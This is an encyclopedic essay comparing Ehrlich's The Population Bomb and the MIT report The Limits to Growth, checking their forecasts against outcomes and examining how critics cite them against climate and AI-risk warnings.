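# The Population Bomb and The Limits to Growth as Precedents for Dismissing Catastrophe Warnings

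## What did the two books say, and why did they matter?

*The Population Bomb* (1968), a popular paperback by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, said that population had outrun the food supply and that mass famine would follow within years. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a computer model to study how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. Both sold millions of copies and became central texts of the environmental movement. Critics have since cited them as proof that expert warnings of catastrophe turn out to be wrong, most recently against people who warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower much of humanity. But the books made different kinds of claims over different time spans, so a judgement on one does not apply to the other.

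### Malthus and the population scare

The reasoning behind both books goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population grows in proportion to its size, while the food supply can grow only by roughly fixed amounts. Population would therefore press against the food supply until later marriage and fewer births, or else hunger, disease and war, limited it. Growing more food would bring only temporary relief, because more people would survive to eat it. New crops and farming techniques held off the crisis in the nineteenth century, and according to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* in Environmental History, "Malthusian" came to mean excessively gloomy about complex social problems. Twentieth-century writers who revived the argument, often extending it from food to soil, minerals and pollution, are called neo-Malthusians.

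A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) uses a French children's riddle to show how suddenly such growth reaches a limit. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days, choking off everything else in it. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond. The plant covers only about 3 percent of the water on day 25 and reaches half on day 29, which leaves the owner one day to act.

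A quantity growing at *r* percent a year doubles in roughly 70/*r* years. World population was 3.6 billion in 1970 and growing at 2.1 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 33 years. The growth rate had also risen since 1650, when it was about 0.3 percent and the doubling time was nearly 250 years.

By then neo-Malthusian books had been appearing for two decades. In 1948 two American conservationists, William Vogt in *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn in *Our Plundered Planet*, warned that people were using up the land that fed them. Vogt argued that humans obey the same biological laws as other species, and that any species that exhausts its resources crashes. Ehrlich and his housemates passed Vogt's book around as students at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. In 1960 some scientists even set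 a date on which overpopulation would bring doomsday, as DeGeurin (2026) recalls in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

The year before Ehrlich's book came out, William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!*. They took it as settled that hunger in poor countries would soon exceed what American grain could relieve, and proposed allocating the grain by triage, the battlefield practice of sorting the wounded. The United States would feed countries that could become self-sufficient and cut off those it judged beyond saving. Ehrlich praised the brothers' "courage and foresight" and adopted their scheme.

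Officials shared Ehrlich's fear, though most of them put it less bluntly. Marriner Eccles, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in 1961 that population growth might prove more explosive than the hydrogen bomb. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* recounts that when the Washington Post ran an article in which Ehrlich expected vast famines between 1970 and 1985, Senator Joseph Tydings of Maryland praised it the next day and entered it in the Congressional Record. In 1969 U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said its members had "perhaps ten years" to form a partnership against the arms race, environmental decline and the population explosion before these problems grew beyond control. The World Bank and the United Nations Population Fund, among others, paid for programmes to lower birth rates in poor countries.

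### *The Population Bomb*

At the start of 1968 Ehrlich was an entomologist, known to his peers for work on how butterflies and flowering plants evolve together but to hardly anyone else. His lectures on population had led to talks for alumni groups and then to local radio. David Brower, the executive director of the Sierra Club, a conservation group, asked him to write a book quickly in the hope, which Ehrlich later called naive, of influencing that year's presidential election. Air & Space reports that Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote the first draft in about three weeks from his lecture notes. They wanted to call it *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but Brower and the publisher thought this ponderous and borrowed a title from a pamphlet published by the businessman Hugh Moore. The publisher also left Anne's name off the cover, believing that single-author books get more attention, so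 the forecasts are usually attributed to Paul alone.

*The Population Bomb* opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), a review in a Detroit underground newspaper, quoted the lines that follow from the paperback. They predict famines in the 1970s, with hundreds of millions of people starving to death "in spite of any crash programs" begun now. The Ehrlichs added that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". In later editions they extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

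The Population Bomb also covers more than population. Its first chapter discusses too many people, too little food and "a dying planet", the last of which includes pesticides, erosion, lead and air pollution. Ehrlich thought that environmental decline might cause more death in the long run than any food shortage. He wanted the United States to start by bringing its own population growth to zero or below, through taxes that rose with each additional child and a federal department with wide powers over population and the environment. Near the end, the Ehrlichs conceded that their forecasts might be wrong but argued that the measures would do good anyway.

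Readers of The Population Bomb tend to remember the taxi ride Ehrlich took through a Delhi slum in 1966. He wrote that after it he had "known the feel of overpopulation". Air & Space points out that Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million, yet nobody wrote about Paris that way. Sunita Narain, who heads a Delhi environmental think tank, attributes the crowding to migrants whom the government was drawing to new factories, not to births. Her objection belongs to a line of criticism that began soon after the book was published, when Ehrlich's detractors argued that population size explains little about environmental damage because people who live differently do very different amounts of it. The biologist Barry Commoner made this argument from the left and added that the burden of Ehrlich's remedies would fall on the poor.

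The book was slow to succeed. No major newspaper reviewed it for four months, and the New York Times gave it one paragraph almost a year after its release. Then, in February 1970, Johnny Carson had Ehrlich on NBC's *Tonight Show*. Carson was wary of professors, but Ehrlich was funny and direct, and thousands of letters came in. In April, just before the first Earth Day, Carson brought him back for more than an hour before an audience of tens of millions. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that Ehrlich appeared on the programme more than 20 times, and that the book was reprinted 20 times by 1971 and sold more than two million copies. Ehrlich also became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a campaign group he had founded in 1968 with Richard Bowers and Charles Remington. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, written after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, credits the book with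 making him one of the most influential scientists of the twentieth century, and one of the more controversial.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* began with Aurelio Peccei's worry that governments were treating connected problems one at a time. In April 1968 Peccei, an Italian manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, gathered thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries at the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome. That meeting led to the Club of Rome, which by 1972 had about seventy members, none of them in public office. They believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl, inflation and many other problems affected one another, and that existing institutions could no longer cope with the combination.

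In the summer of 1970, Jay Forrester showed the Club of Rome a first model of the whole world. Forrester was an MIT professor and a pioneer of system dynamics, a method of simulating anything from a factory to a city as a set of feedback loops. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for a fuller model with a grant of $200,000, according to the Club's own history. Dennis Meadows directed the team of seventeen that built this model, World3, which tracks how population, food production, industrial production, nonrenewable resources and pollution affect each other. Donella Meadows worked on population and wrote the plain-language account that became The Limits to Growth. Jørgen Randers and William Behrens are also named as authors.

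*The Limits to Growth* drew three conclusions. First, if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, humanity would reach the limits of the planet "sometime within the next one hundred years", and the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Second, people could alter those trends and settle into a stable state in which everyone's basic material needs were met. Third, the sooner they began, the better their chances. The second conclusion differs from *The Population Bomb*, which says on its first page that it is too late to prevent the famines. The two books also cover different periods, since Ehrlich was writing about the next decade or two and the MIT team's graphs run to 2100.

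Dennis Meadows presented the work at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. The organisers originally had in mind a meeting of a few dozen scientists, but it grew into an event for hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press, according to *How to change the paradigm* (2023), an article on the Club of Rome's website by the makers of a podcast about the book. The popular account went on sale before the team had finished its technical report, so for about two years most readers could not inspect all the model's assumptions in full. This was awkward because the team had named openness as one of the model's advantages over intuition, on the grounds that every assumption was written down precisely and anyone could inspect and criticise it.

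Economists attacked *The Limits to Growth* at once. Henry Wallich of Yale dismissed it as "nonsense". Wilfred Beckerman, who used his inaugural lecture at University College London to attack it, called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", and a group of Columbia economists wrote in the New York Times that it illustrated the computing maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Purvis, in an essay also titled *The Limits to Growth*, judges that these first responses came more from prejudice than from close study of the model. That is partly fair, but the team had given its critics little to study. Some natural scientists were also unpersuaded. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, said at the launch that pollution was a matter of "poor housekeeping" which companies were already fixing.

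The book had admirers in government. Elliot Richardson, President Nixon's secretary for health and education, thought the study was too thorough, and the possible consequences too disastrous, to risk underestimating. He pointed out that the United States already prepared for far less likely disasters, and he commissioned his own inquiry. The book also sold widely, though counts vary. The Nation's *The Limits to Growth* gives 12 million copies in 37 languages. It says the book sold because many people in rich countries already felt that the world was moving too fast and in the wrong direction, and the book seemed to prove it scientifically.

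### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, with or without a date or a probability. A scenario, in modelling, is a course of events calculated from stated assumptions, without a claim that it will happen. Most of Ehrlich's well-known claims are forecasts. The one on the first page of *The Population Bomb* includes a decade, a rough death toll and a clause ruling out rescue, which make it easy to test. The clause also removes a defence available to most people who issue warnings, that the disaster was avoided because others listened and acted.

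The MIT team published scenarios in The Limits to Growth. In the standard run, the relationships of 1900 to 1970 continue without major policy change, and the result is overshoot and collapse, meaning growth past what resources can sustain, followed by a steep fall. In other runs, the team changed an assumption, such as the size of the resource stock. They wrote that the graphs "are not exact predictions", and they deliberately omitted the vertical scales and kept the time axis vague. They compared the scenarios to a ball thrown straight up, which anyone can say will rise, slow, and fall back, but they lacked the measurements to say how high it would go or when it would land. Such a scenario is harder to refute than a forecast, because a critic has to show either that the model's relationships were wrong or that the world kept to the assumptions and something else happened. If the world departed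 from those assumptions, a different outcome does not test the scenario.

Neither book kept strictly to one kind of claim. The Population Bomb included three imagined histories of the coming years, the worst ending in nuclear war and the most optimistic in up to half a billion deaths from starvation. Ehrlich called them scenarios, though nobody had calculated them from anything, and told readers that they were "just possibilities, not predictions". Decades later he complained to Air & Space that people kept quoting them as predictions. His complaint is fair for those passages, but not for the opening page or for what he said elsewhere. In 1970 he told CBS News, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come."

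Meadows and colleagues also strayed into forecasting, though less far. Despite all their cautions about prediction, they wrote that population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast assumes no major change in the present system, and the century ends in 2072.

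## How are the two books used to dismiss later warnings?

Critics who cite the two books against a newer warning seldom distinguish Ehrlich's forecasts from the MIT team's scenarios. They usually put both in a list of failed predictions and conclude that the latest warning will fail too. For decades, critics used this track-record argument mainly against environmentalism, and above all against warnings about climate change. Since 2023, several writers have used it against people who warn about advanced AI.

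### Against climate warnings

*A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (Defant, 2026) covers population, resources, pollution, global cooling, sea levels, extinctions, climate, polar bears, deserts and wildfires. It begins with *The Population Bomb* and the Paddocks' *Famine 1975!*, and discusses *The Limits to Growth* under resources. Defant draws the fairly mild conclusion that alarming projections often underestimate how far institutions, technology, law and conservation can change the course of a problem, which allows that the problem may have been real.

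President Trump used a much shorter list of past predictions at Davos in January 2020. He told his audience to reject "the perennial prophets of doom", the heirs of "yesterday's foolish fortune-tellers", who had predicted an overpopulation crisis in the 1960s, mass starvation in the 1970s and an end of oil in the 1990s. He named neither book and did not mention climate change in that passage, but the setting made it plain that he meant climate warnings. He spoke minutes before the activist Greta Thunberg addressed a session called Averting a Climate Apocalypse, according to the World Economic Forum's *At Davos, Trump urges the world to ignore the 'prophets of doom'* (2020).

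Bjorn Lomborg, who wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, argued in a 2012 Foreign Affairs essay that the MIT team behind *The Limits to Growth* got the story "spectacularly wrong". The Wilson Quarterly's *Revisiting an alarmist classic* (2012) summarised the essay. His examples include mercury, which the team had listed as dangerously scarce. Manufacturers found better materials for thermometers and batteries and now barely use it. Lomborg also thought the book was still doing damage because it had taught rich countries to worry about the wrong things. In his account, they embraced recycling and organic farming but took little interest in air pollution, which contributes to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

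The Wilson Quarterly's summary also turned a scenario into a dated forecast. It said that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted a collapse around 2010, and that the world was now safely past its "predicted expiration date". The book's scenario had placed the collapse sometime in the next hundred years, without naming a year.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry made a fuller case in Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025). He starts in August 1971, when the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad obtained a draft of *The Limits to Growth* and ran the headline "Disaster threatens the world". He then discusses Ehrlich alongside the Club of Rome and observes that food and raw materials have since become more plentiful, although there are far more people.

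Boudry also considers the reply that these forecasts were self-defeating, meaning that they failed to come true because people acted on them. He rejects it because "humanity never changed course in the way the Club of Rome counseled". Population and output kept growing, and he credits better crops, fertiliser and irrigation with preventing the famines. He is less convincing on pollution. His own examples include the ban on lead in petrol and the 1987 Montreal Protocol against ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol followed an alarm raised by scientists, including Sherwood Rowland, who told his wife in 1974 that his work might mean "the end of the world".

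Boudry uses the 1970s to discredit degrowth, the proposal to shrink economic output deliberately. He argues that if governments had stopped growth when the Club of Rome told them to, nobody would have developed cheap solar panels or lithium-ion batteries. He does not argue that climate change is a false alarm, and he wants carbon emissions to fall to zero.

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 prompted more such pieces. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) called him a false prophet and counted former vice president Al Gore among his "progeny".

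### Against AI risk warnings

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote in Time that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) came out the same week. It opens with Ehrlich's line about the end coming within 15 years, without naming him at first, and suggests that readers might take the words for Yudkowsky's. The article calls both men fatalists who left the public nothing to do but wait for death. That description fits the first page of *The Population Bomb*, but it fits Yudkowsky less well, because he demanded that governments track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres by air strike, a demand the same article objects to.

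Pessimists Archive also responds directly to Yudkowsky's comparison of a human fight against a superintelligent AI to a ten-year-old playing a strong chess program. The article argues that chess is bounded and easy to simulate, so a program can play itself millions of times, while the real world offers no such practice. This objection may or may not be good, but its strength doesn't depend on anything Ehrlich wrote.

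Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, uses both books in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He presents AI as the latest in a series of feared technological apocalypses that began after the First World War and includes bombing, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Ehrlich appears twice, for his warnings about overpopulation and for later helping to organise the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge "apart from the broader trend".

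The comparison came up again after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a widely shared thread on X explaining why he left, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) says he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) points out that he was at Anthropic only briefly, reportedly for about six weeks or at most a few months.

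Three days later, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on an American opinion site, quoted Coxon, then Thunberg in 2018 on fossil fuels, then Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next decade. The editors wrote that they would be concerned if they had not already heard "countless predictions" of this kind from experts. They also cited President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, and noted that America's reserves have grown by 28 percent since then. Their heading shortened Coxon's sentence to "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", which leaves out whose belief he was reporting.

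The case for dismissing later warnings can be made without either book. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, bases it on failed prophecies of war. He cites the British prime minister who said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller says that after the Cold War people became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI. He also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented those wars, his examples are weaker grounds for ignoring warnings than he suggests.

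Critics of the AI industry also use this argument, but with different examples. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) treats Coxon's warning as a form of advertising. Jones compares it to Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's fifteen-year-old forecast that a man would be on Mars within ten years. So one critic groups the warning with failed environmental alarms, and another groups it with failed sales pitches. Much of the dispute is about which reference class, or set of past cases, the warning should be judged by.

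The closest example from inside the AI industry is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which his venture capital firm a16z published in October 2023. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth" among the names of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He groups these ideas together but does not argue that a failed forecast counts against a new one. No legislator, government official or head of an AI company seems to have cited either book against an AI risk warning yet, although a passing remark would be easy to miss. At Davos, Trump mentioned AI only as an industry that needed trained workers.

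### How an apocalypse story spreads

Landau-Taylor's essay is more ambitious than the others because it tries to explain why such warnings keep coming. He argues that an apocalypse story begins with intellectuals who describe a danger that would destroy civilisation if it went to its extreme. In his view they are usually right, given their assumptions, since enough global warming, for example, would kill everyone. At this stage few people outside their circle notice.

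Some of these intellectuals then vividly describe the disaster arriving within a decade or two, and their arguments become looser. Careful authors say the description is only a model or an illustration, and Landau-Taylor gives *The Limits to Growth* as an example. Activists, journalists and film-makers retell the story without these caveats, sometimes because they never understood them and often because they want something more sensational. The public learns that the story comes from respectable experts but hears little of what they said. People then expect the apocalypse within twenty or thirty years. When it does not happen, they lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

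Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and he finds it in the literature on AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when AI might transform the world. She conceded that it assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because that path was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, needed a clarifying note after readers took the title for a forecast of doom in that year. The note explained that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, while their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor holds careful authors partly responsible, since they are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular versions.

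His account fits the history of *The Limits to Growth* well, but it explains less well which fears catch on. Engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines never caused mass anxiety. He attributes this partly to activists' choices and partly to a poor fit with the idea that industrial civilisation will perish through its own hubris, but an engineered pandemic would seem to fit that idea perfectly. His account also describes how a true warning would spread, since specialists would also be the first to notice a real danger and journalists would simplify it just as much.

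### Five claims in one argument

People who use the track-record argument usually treat five claims as one. The claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

The simplest argument drawn from the two books is that warnings of catastrophe rarely come true. Technology has not destroyed civilisation in the century since the First World War, so a person who dismissed every prediction that it would has been right every time. People can use this argument without understanding crop yields or neural networks. Specialists disagree about AI and most people cannot check their arguments, but anyone can check whether the famines of the 1970s happened. Ehrlich is an especially useful example because his predictions were so definite. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker one because the century it covers is not over. The blogger Scott Alexander, among others, has questioned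 whether failed predictions in one field are much evidence about a danger in another.

A critic who argues that a new warning repeats an old error in reasoning needs only one good precedent. In *The Doom Franchise*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) traces the error to extrapolating exponential curves, which reach alarming levels if extended far enough. Ehrlich did this with rough arithmetic, the MIT team did it with a computer, and Recht thinks *AI 2027* does it again for machine intelligence. In Recht's view, charts and simulations then give the result an "illusory objectivity" that shuts non-specialists out of the debate.

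Lomborg says the curves omit people's ability to discover and innovate. Boudry says they omit prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and lead mining companies to look for more of it and manufacturers to look for substitutes. Pessimists Archive makes a similar objection about AI, accusing Yudkowsky of assuming that extra intelligence never brings diminishing returns. If a forecast does extend a trend and leave out whatever would slow it, a critic can explain in advance why it will fail. Recht himself does not find this reassuring. He calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts" because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars want to build, and he thinks people should be frightened by what those companies want.

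Landau-Taylor's favourite claim is that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Most people's best reason to take a warning seriously is that many eminent people do, but if society would have embraced some story of doom anyway, the popularity of this one is poor evidence that the danger is real. He points out that nuclear winter replaced fallout when the fear of fallout faded, that global warming likewise replaced pollution, and that calls for world government have accompanied each new danger. Pessimists Archive instead attributes the demand to evolution, which it says inclined humans to see doom where there is none. This fits poorly with Landau-Taylor's account, because an evolved habit should appear in every age, and he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before 1914, despite more than a century of factories and railways. The closest match he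 finds is in Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgement.

Critics also complain that the warners never admit error. Defant recalls Ehrlich saying in a 2015 documentary that his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote the book again. The Spectator Australia's *Paul Ehrlich's bad ideas won't go away* (2026) jokes that being the world's leading Malthusian is an agreeable position because nobody can ever quite prove you wrong. Admirers can be as reluctant to admit error. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects that a tribute published that November in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

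The complaint's serious point is that listeners learn nothing about the danger from confidence that stays the same whatever happens. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years the world must go without ending before one concludes that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong". Pessimists Archive puts the question to Yudkowsky and predicts that no date will ever satisfy him. But critics are describing two kinds of behaviour. Ehrlich gave dates, for which even Demsas gives him some credit, and refused to concede when they passed. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates, and others give a probability, which, Mueller jokes, lets them say afterwards that they were "90 percent right".

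Finally, critics say that acting on a false alarm does harm. This counters the Ehrlichs' defence that their measures would do good even if the forecasts proved wrong. Pessimists Archive blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and expects a pause in AI to kill people who would have been saved by drugs discovered with its help. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". Trump objects that alarmists always want more power.

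The claim is strong because it applies even when the warning is plausible. A policy can harm real people whether or not the danger exists, but its benefits come only if the danger is real, so "better safe than sorry" is not a sufficient reason to act. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone can accept this and still oppose a particular law. But critics then have to argue against each measure separately. The six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems that Musk and others called for in a 2023 open letter would do very different harm from bombing data centres.

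## Which of Ehrlich's forecasts were wrong?

Critics quote Ehrlich from the main text of *The Population Bomb*, the imagined histories in its second chapter, and his remarks to reporters and audiences after he became famous. These sources don't deserve equal weight. The book's main forecasts about famine and death rates were badly wrong, and he stated them without qualification. Most of the wildest quotations come from outside the book, and some are known only from other people's accounts.

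The table covers twelve claims. An asterisk marks wording taken from a later quotation rather than the original speech or article. Several of the outcome figures come from the libertarian magazine Reason. Its obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, is hostile to Ehrlich but gives figures for population, mortality and diet.

| Forecast | Source and date | Outcome |
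|---|---|---|
| In the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" | Book, prologue, 1968 | Wrong. The decade's large famines killed about 3 million people on high estimates |
| "Nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate" | Book, prologue, 1968 | Wrong. Deaths per 1,000 people fell from 12 in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| Nobody who knows India thinks it will be self-sufficient in food "by 1971, if ever" | Book, main text, 1968 | Narrowly right about 1971, wrong about "if ever" |
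| India cannot feed "two hundred million more people by 1980" | Raymond Ewell, whom the book quotes with approval, 1968 | Wrong. India added roughly 175 million people between 1967 and 1980 without mass famine |
| It would be "foolish in the extreme" to expect birth rates to fall across poor countries as they had in Japan, Taiwan and Korea | Book, main text, 1968 | Wrong for most of Asia and Latin America. Much of Africa still has high birth rates |
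| World population is doubling about every 37 years | Book, main text, 1968 | Close. It doubled from 3.5 billion in a little over 40 years |
| Lake Michigan will "soon follow" Lake Erie "in extinction" | Book, main text, 1968 | Wrong. Both lakes support fisheries |
| At best, famine kills up to half a billion people before 1985 | Book, third scenario, 1968 | Did not happen, though Ehrlich did not offer it as a forecast |
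| With bad luck, "everybody will disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years"* | New York Times, August 1969 | Wrong. World population passed 5 billion in the 1980s |
| At least 100 to 200 million people a year will starve within ten years* | *Mademoiselle*, April 1970 | Wrong. The lower figure is more than twice the number who then died each year of all causes |
| "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" | CBS News interview, 1970 | Wrong. In 1985 population was nearly 5 billion and people were living longer |
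| England "will not exist in the year 2000"* | Probably a talk in Britain, about 1971 | Wrong. England had about 49 million people |

### The famine forecast

Ehrlich was more careful in the book's chapter on food than in its prologue, which left out his uncertainty. He wrote in the chapter that the exact scale of the coming famines was difficult to guess. The misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, but massive famines would arrive "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised readers to plan as though they were correct. That was a reasonable way to present an uncertain danger, but even his optimistic case was too gloomy. The share of people in poor countries who had too little to eat fell by nearly half over the next two decades.

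Ehrlich's evidence was a short run of bad harvests. According to figures he took from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, poor weather in 1965 and 1966 wiped out a decade of gains in food production in developing countries, and food per person worldwide fell by about 2 percent in 1966. The 1967 harvest was expected to raise food per person to 5 or 6 percent above the 1966 level, still below that of 1964. Ehrlich attributed the recovery mainly to lucky weather. He mentioned new wheat and rice varieties as a hopeful sign but said it was too early to judge them. The Green Revolution had already begun, and he was treating a temporary drop as the start of a permanent decline.

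The forecast's deadline also moved to the 1980s some time after the February 1970 printing, which still placed the famines in "the 1970's". The Ehrlichs dropped the sentence about India and 1971 from the 1971 edition, after Indian harvests had improved. Later copies therefore contain slightly safer forecasts than the ones that made Ehrlich famous, although the famine forecast failed on either timetable.

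The forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths over ten years failed by a wide margin. That phrase means at least 200 million deaths, or 20 million a year, which is about 5 for every 1,000 people then alive. Those deaths would have raised the world death rate from 12 per 1,000 to about 17, but the rate fell.

### The famines that did happen

Reason overstates the case against Ehrlich when it describes what happened as progress "rather than millions starving". Millions did starve, and the book's critics tend to overlook them.

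A long drought struck the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, from 1968 to the early 1970s. It killed much of the livestock that herding families depended on and, by the usual estimate, about 100,000 people, though nobody counted the deaths well. The same drought reached northern Ethiopia, where between 40,000 and 200,000 people died while the imperial government tried to conceal the famine. The scandal helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974.

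In Bangladesh in 1974, floods put farm labourers out of work as rice prices were soaring. The government counted 26,000 deaths, and outside estimates run as high as 1.5 million. The economist Amartya Sen found that the country had more food per person that year than in 1973 or 1975. People starved because they had lost the wages they needed to buy food. The United States worsened the famine by holding up food shipments because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba.

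Cambodia's rulers caused its famine. After taking power in 1975, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, forced people onto collective farms and seized the rice they grew. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in under four years, perhaps half of them from hunger and disease and the rest mostly by execution. In Ethiopia a decade later, drought again set off a famine, and the military government, which was fighting rebels in the worst-hit provinces, made it worse by attacking markets, restricting relief and moving people by force. Estimates of deaths between 1983 and 1985 range from 400,000 to a million.

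On high estimates, these and the other large famines killed about 3 million people in the 1970s and between 1 and 2 million in the 1980s. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which followed Mao's forced collectivisation of farming, had killed between 15 and 45 million, though outsiders learned its true scale only in the 1980s. *The Population Bomb* appeared a few years after this famine, the deadliest on record, and famine deaths then fell steeply while population rose. Somalia's famine of 2011, one of the worst of its decade, killed about 250,000.

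Population growth may have left some of these countries, especially Bangladesh and Ethiopia, less able to withstand a bad year. But Ehrlich argued that population would grow faster than food production, and that was not the cause of any of these famines. Who starved depended on war, dictatorship and lost wages.

### India

India was Ehrlich's main example, and critics often misquote him on it. The well-known line doubting that India could feed two hundred million more people by 1980 is from Raymond Ewell, an American specialist on fertiliser and food supply. Ewell accepted that India could do so by 2000, and perhaps even by 1990. Ehrlich quoted the passage at length, asked whether Ewell was alone in his pessimism, and answered "Not at all". It is therefore fair to hold Ehrlich partly responsible for the forecast, even though he didn't write it.

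Ehrlich himself wrote the sentence about self-sufficiency. An Indian diplomat had told a conference on hunger that his country hoped to feed itself by 1971, and Ehrlich called this a "fantasy". He cited another expert, Louis Bean, who estimated that Indian grain production was already at its maximum of 93 to 95 million tons, with two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. The harvest reached about 108 million tons in 1970-71 and about 130 million ten years later.

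Ehrlich was narrowly right that India would not be self-sufficient in food by 1971. It still imported about 2 million tons of grain that year, down from about 10 million in 1966, and after a brief respite it had to buy heavily abroad again in the mid-1970s. By the end of the decade it needed very little imported grain. He was wrong to add "if ever", and that error mattered more than the date because he wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries it considered beyond hope. Self-sufficiency only means that a country can do without imports, and many Indian children have remained malnourished since India reached it.

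### Death rates and diets

Ehrlich said that nothing could stop the world death rate from rising substantially, but it has fallen by a third since 1968. Demsas is right to criticize this forecast first, because the death rate is easier to check than a famine toll. Famine tolls can be disputed because hungry people often die of disease and poor countries keep unreliable records.

The crude death rate, or deaths per 1,000 people in a year, is an imperfect measure of health because it depends on how old the population is. A country with many children will have few deaths even if its health care is bad, so rapid population growth lowers the rate by itself. Life expectancy, which doesn't have this problem, rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023, according to Reason, so the improvement was real.

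Diets improved too. Reason reports that the calories available per person have grown by more than a third since the 1960s, and that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 percent in 1969-71 to 8.2 percent in 2024. Those percentages aren't quite comparable, because the UN's 8.2 percent covers the whole world, including rich countries where few people go hungry. But 37 percent of the developing world in 1970 was somewhat over 900 million people, and 8.2 percent of the world in 2024 was about 670 million, so the number of undernourished people fell even though the population more than doubled.

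Hunger has declined unevenly and has not ended, though Ehrlich's critics sometimes write as if it had. In UN figures, about one person in five in Africa was undernourished in 2024, and the world figure was still higher than before the Covid-19 pandemic. But Ehrlich forecast that hunger would rise sharply from its 1968 level, and it fell on every measure.

### The imagined histories

The second chapter contains three stories set in the years up to 1985. In one, China and the United States go to war over Southeast Asia in 1973, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, pollution and pesticide poisoning together become the leading cause of death in the United States, and a nuclear war in 1980 leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. It is unfair to count these details as failed predictions, because Ehrlich told readers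 that none of the stories would come true as written. He also changed the stories, and EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes a different set, with an ice age in Kansas and a fever that kills 120 million people by 1974.

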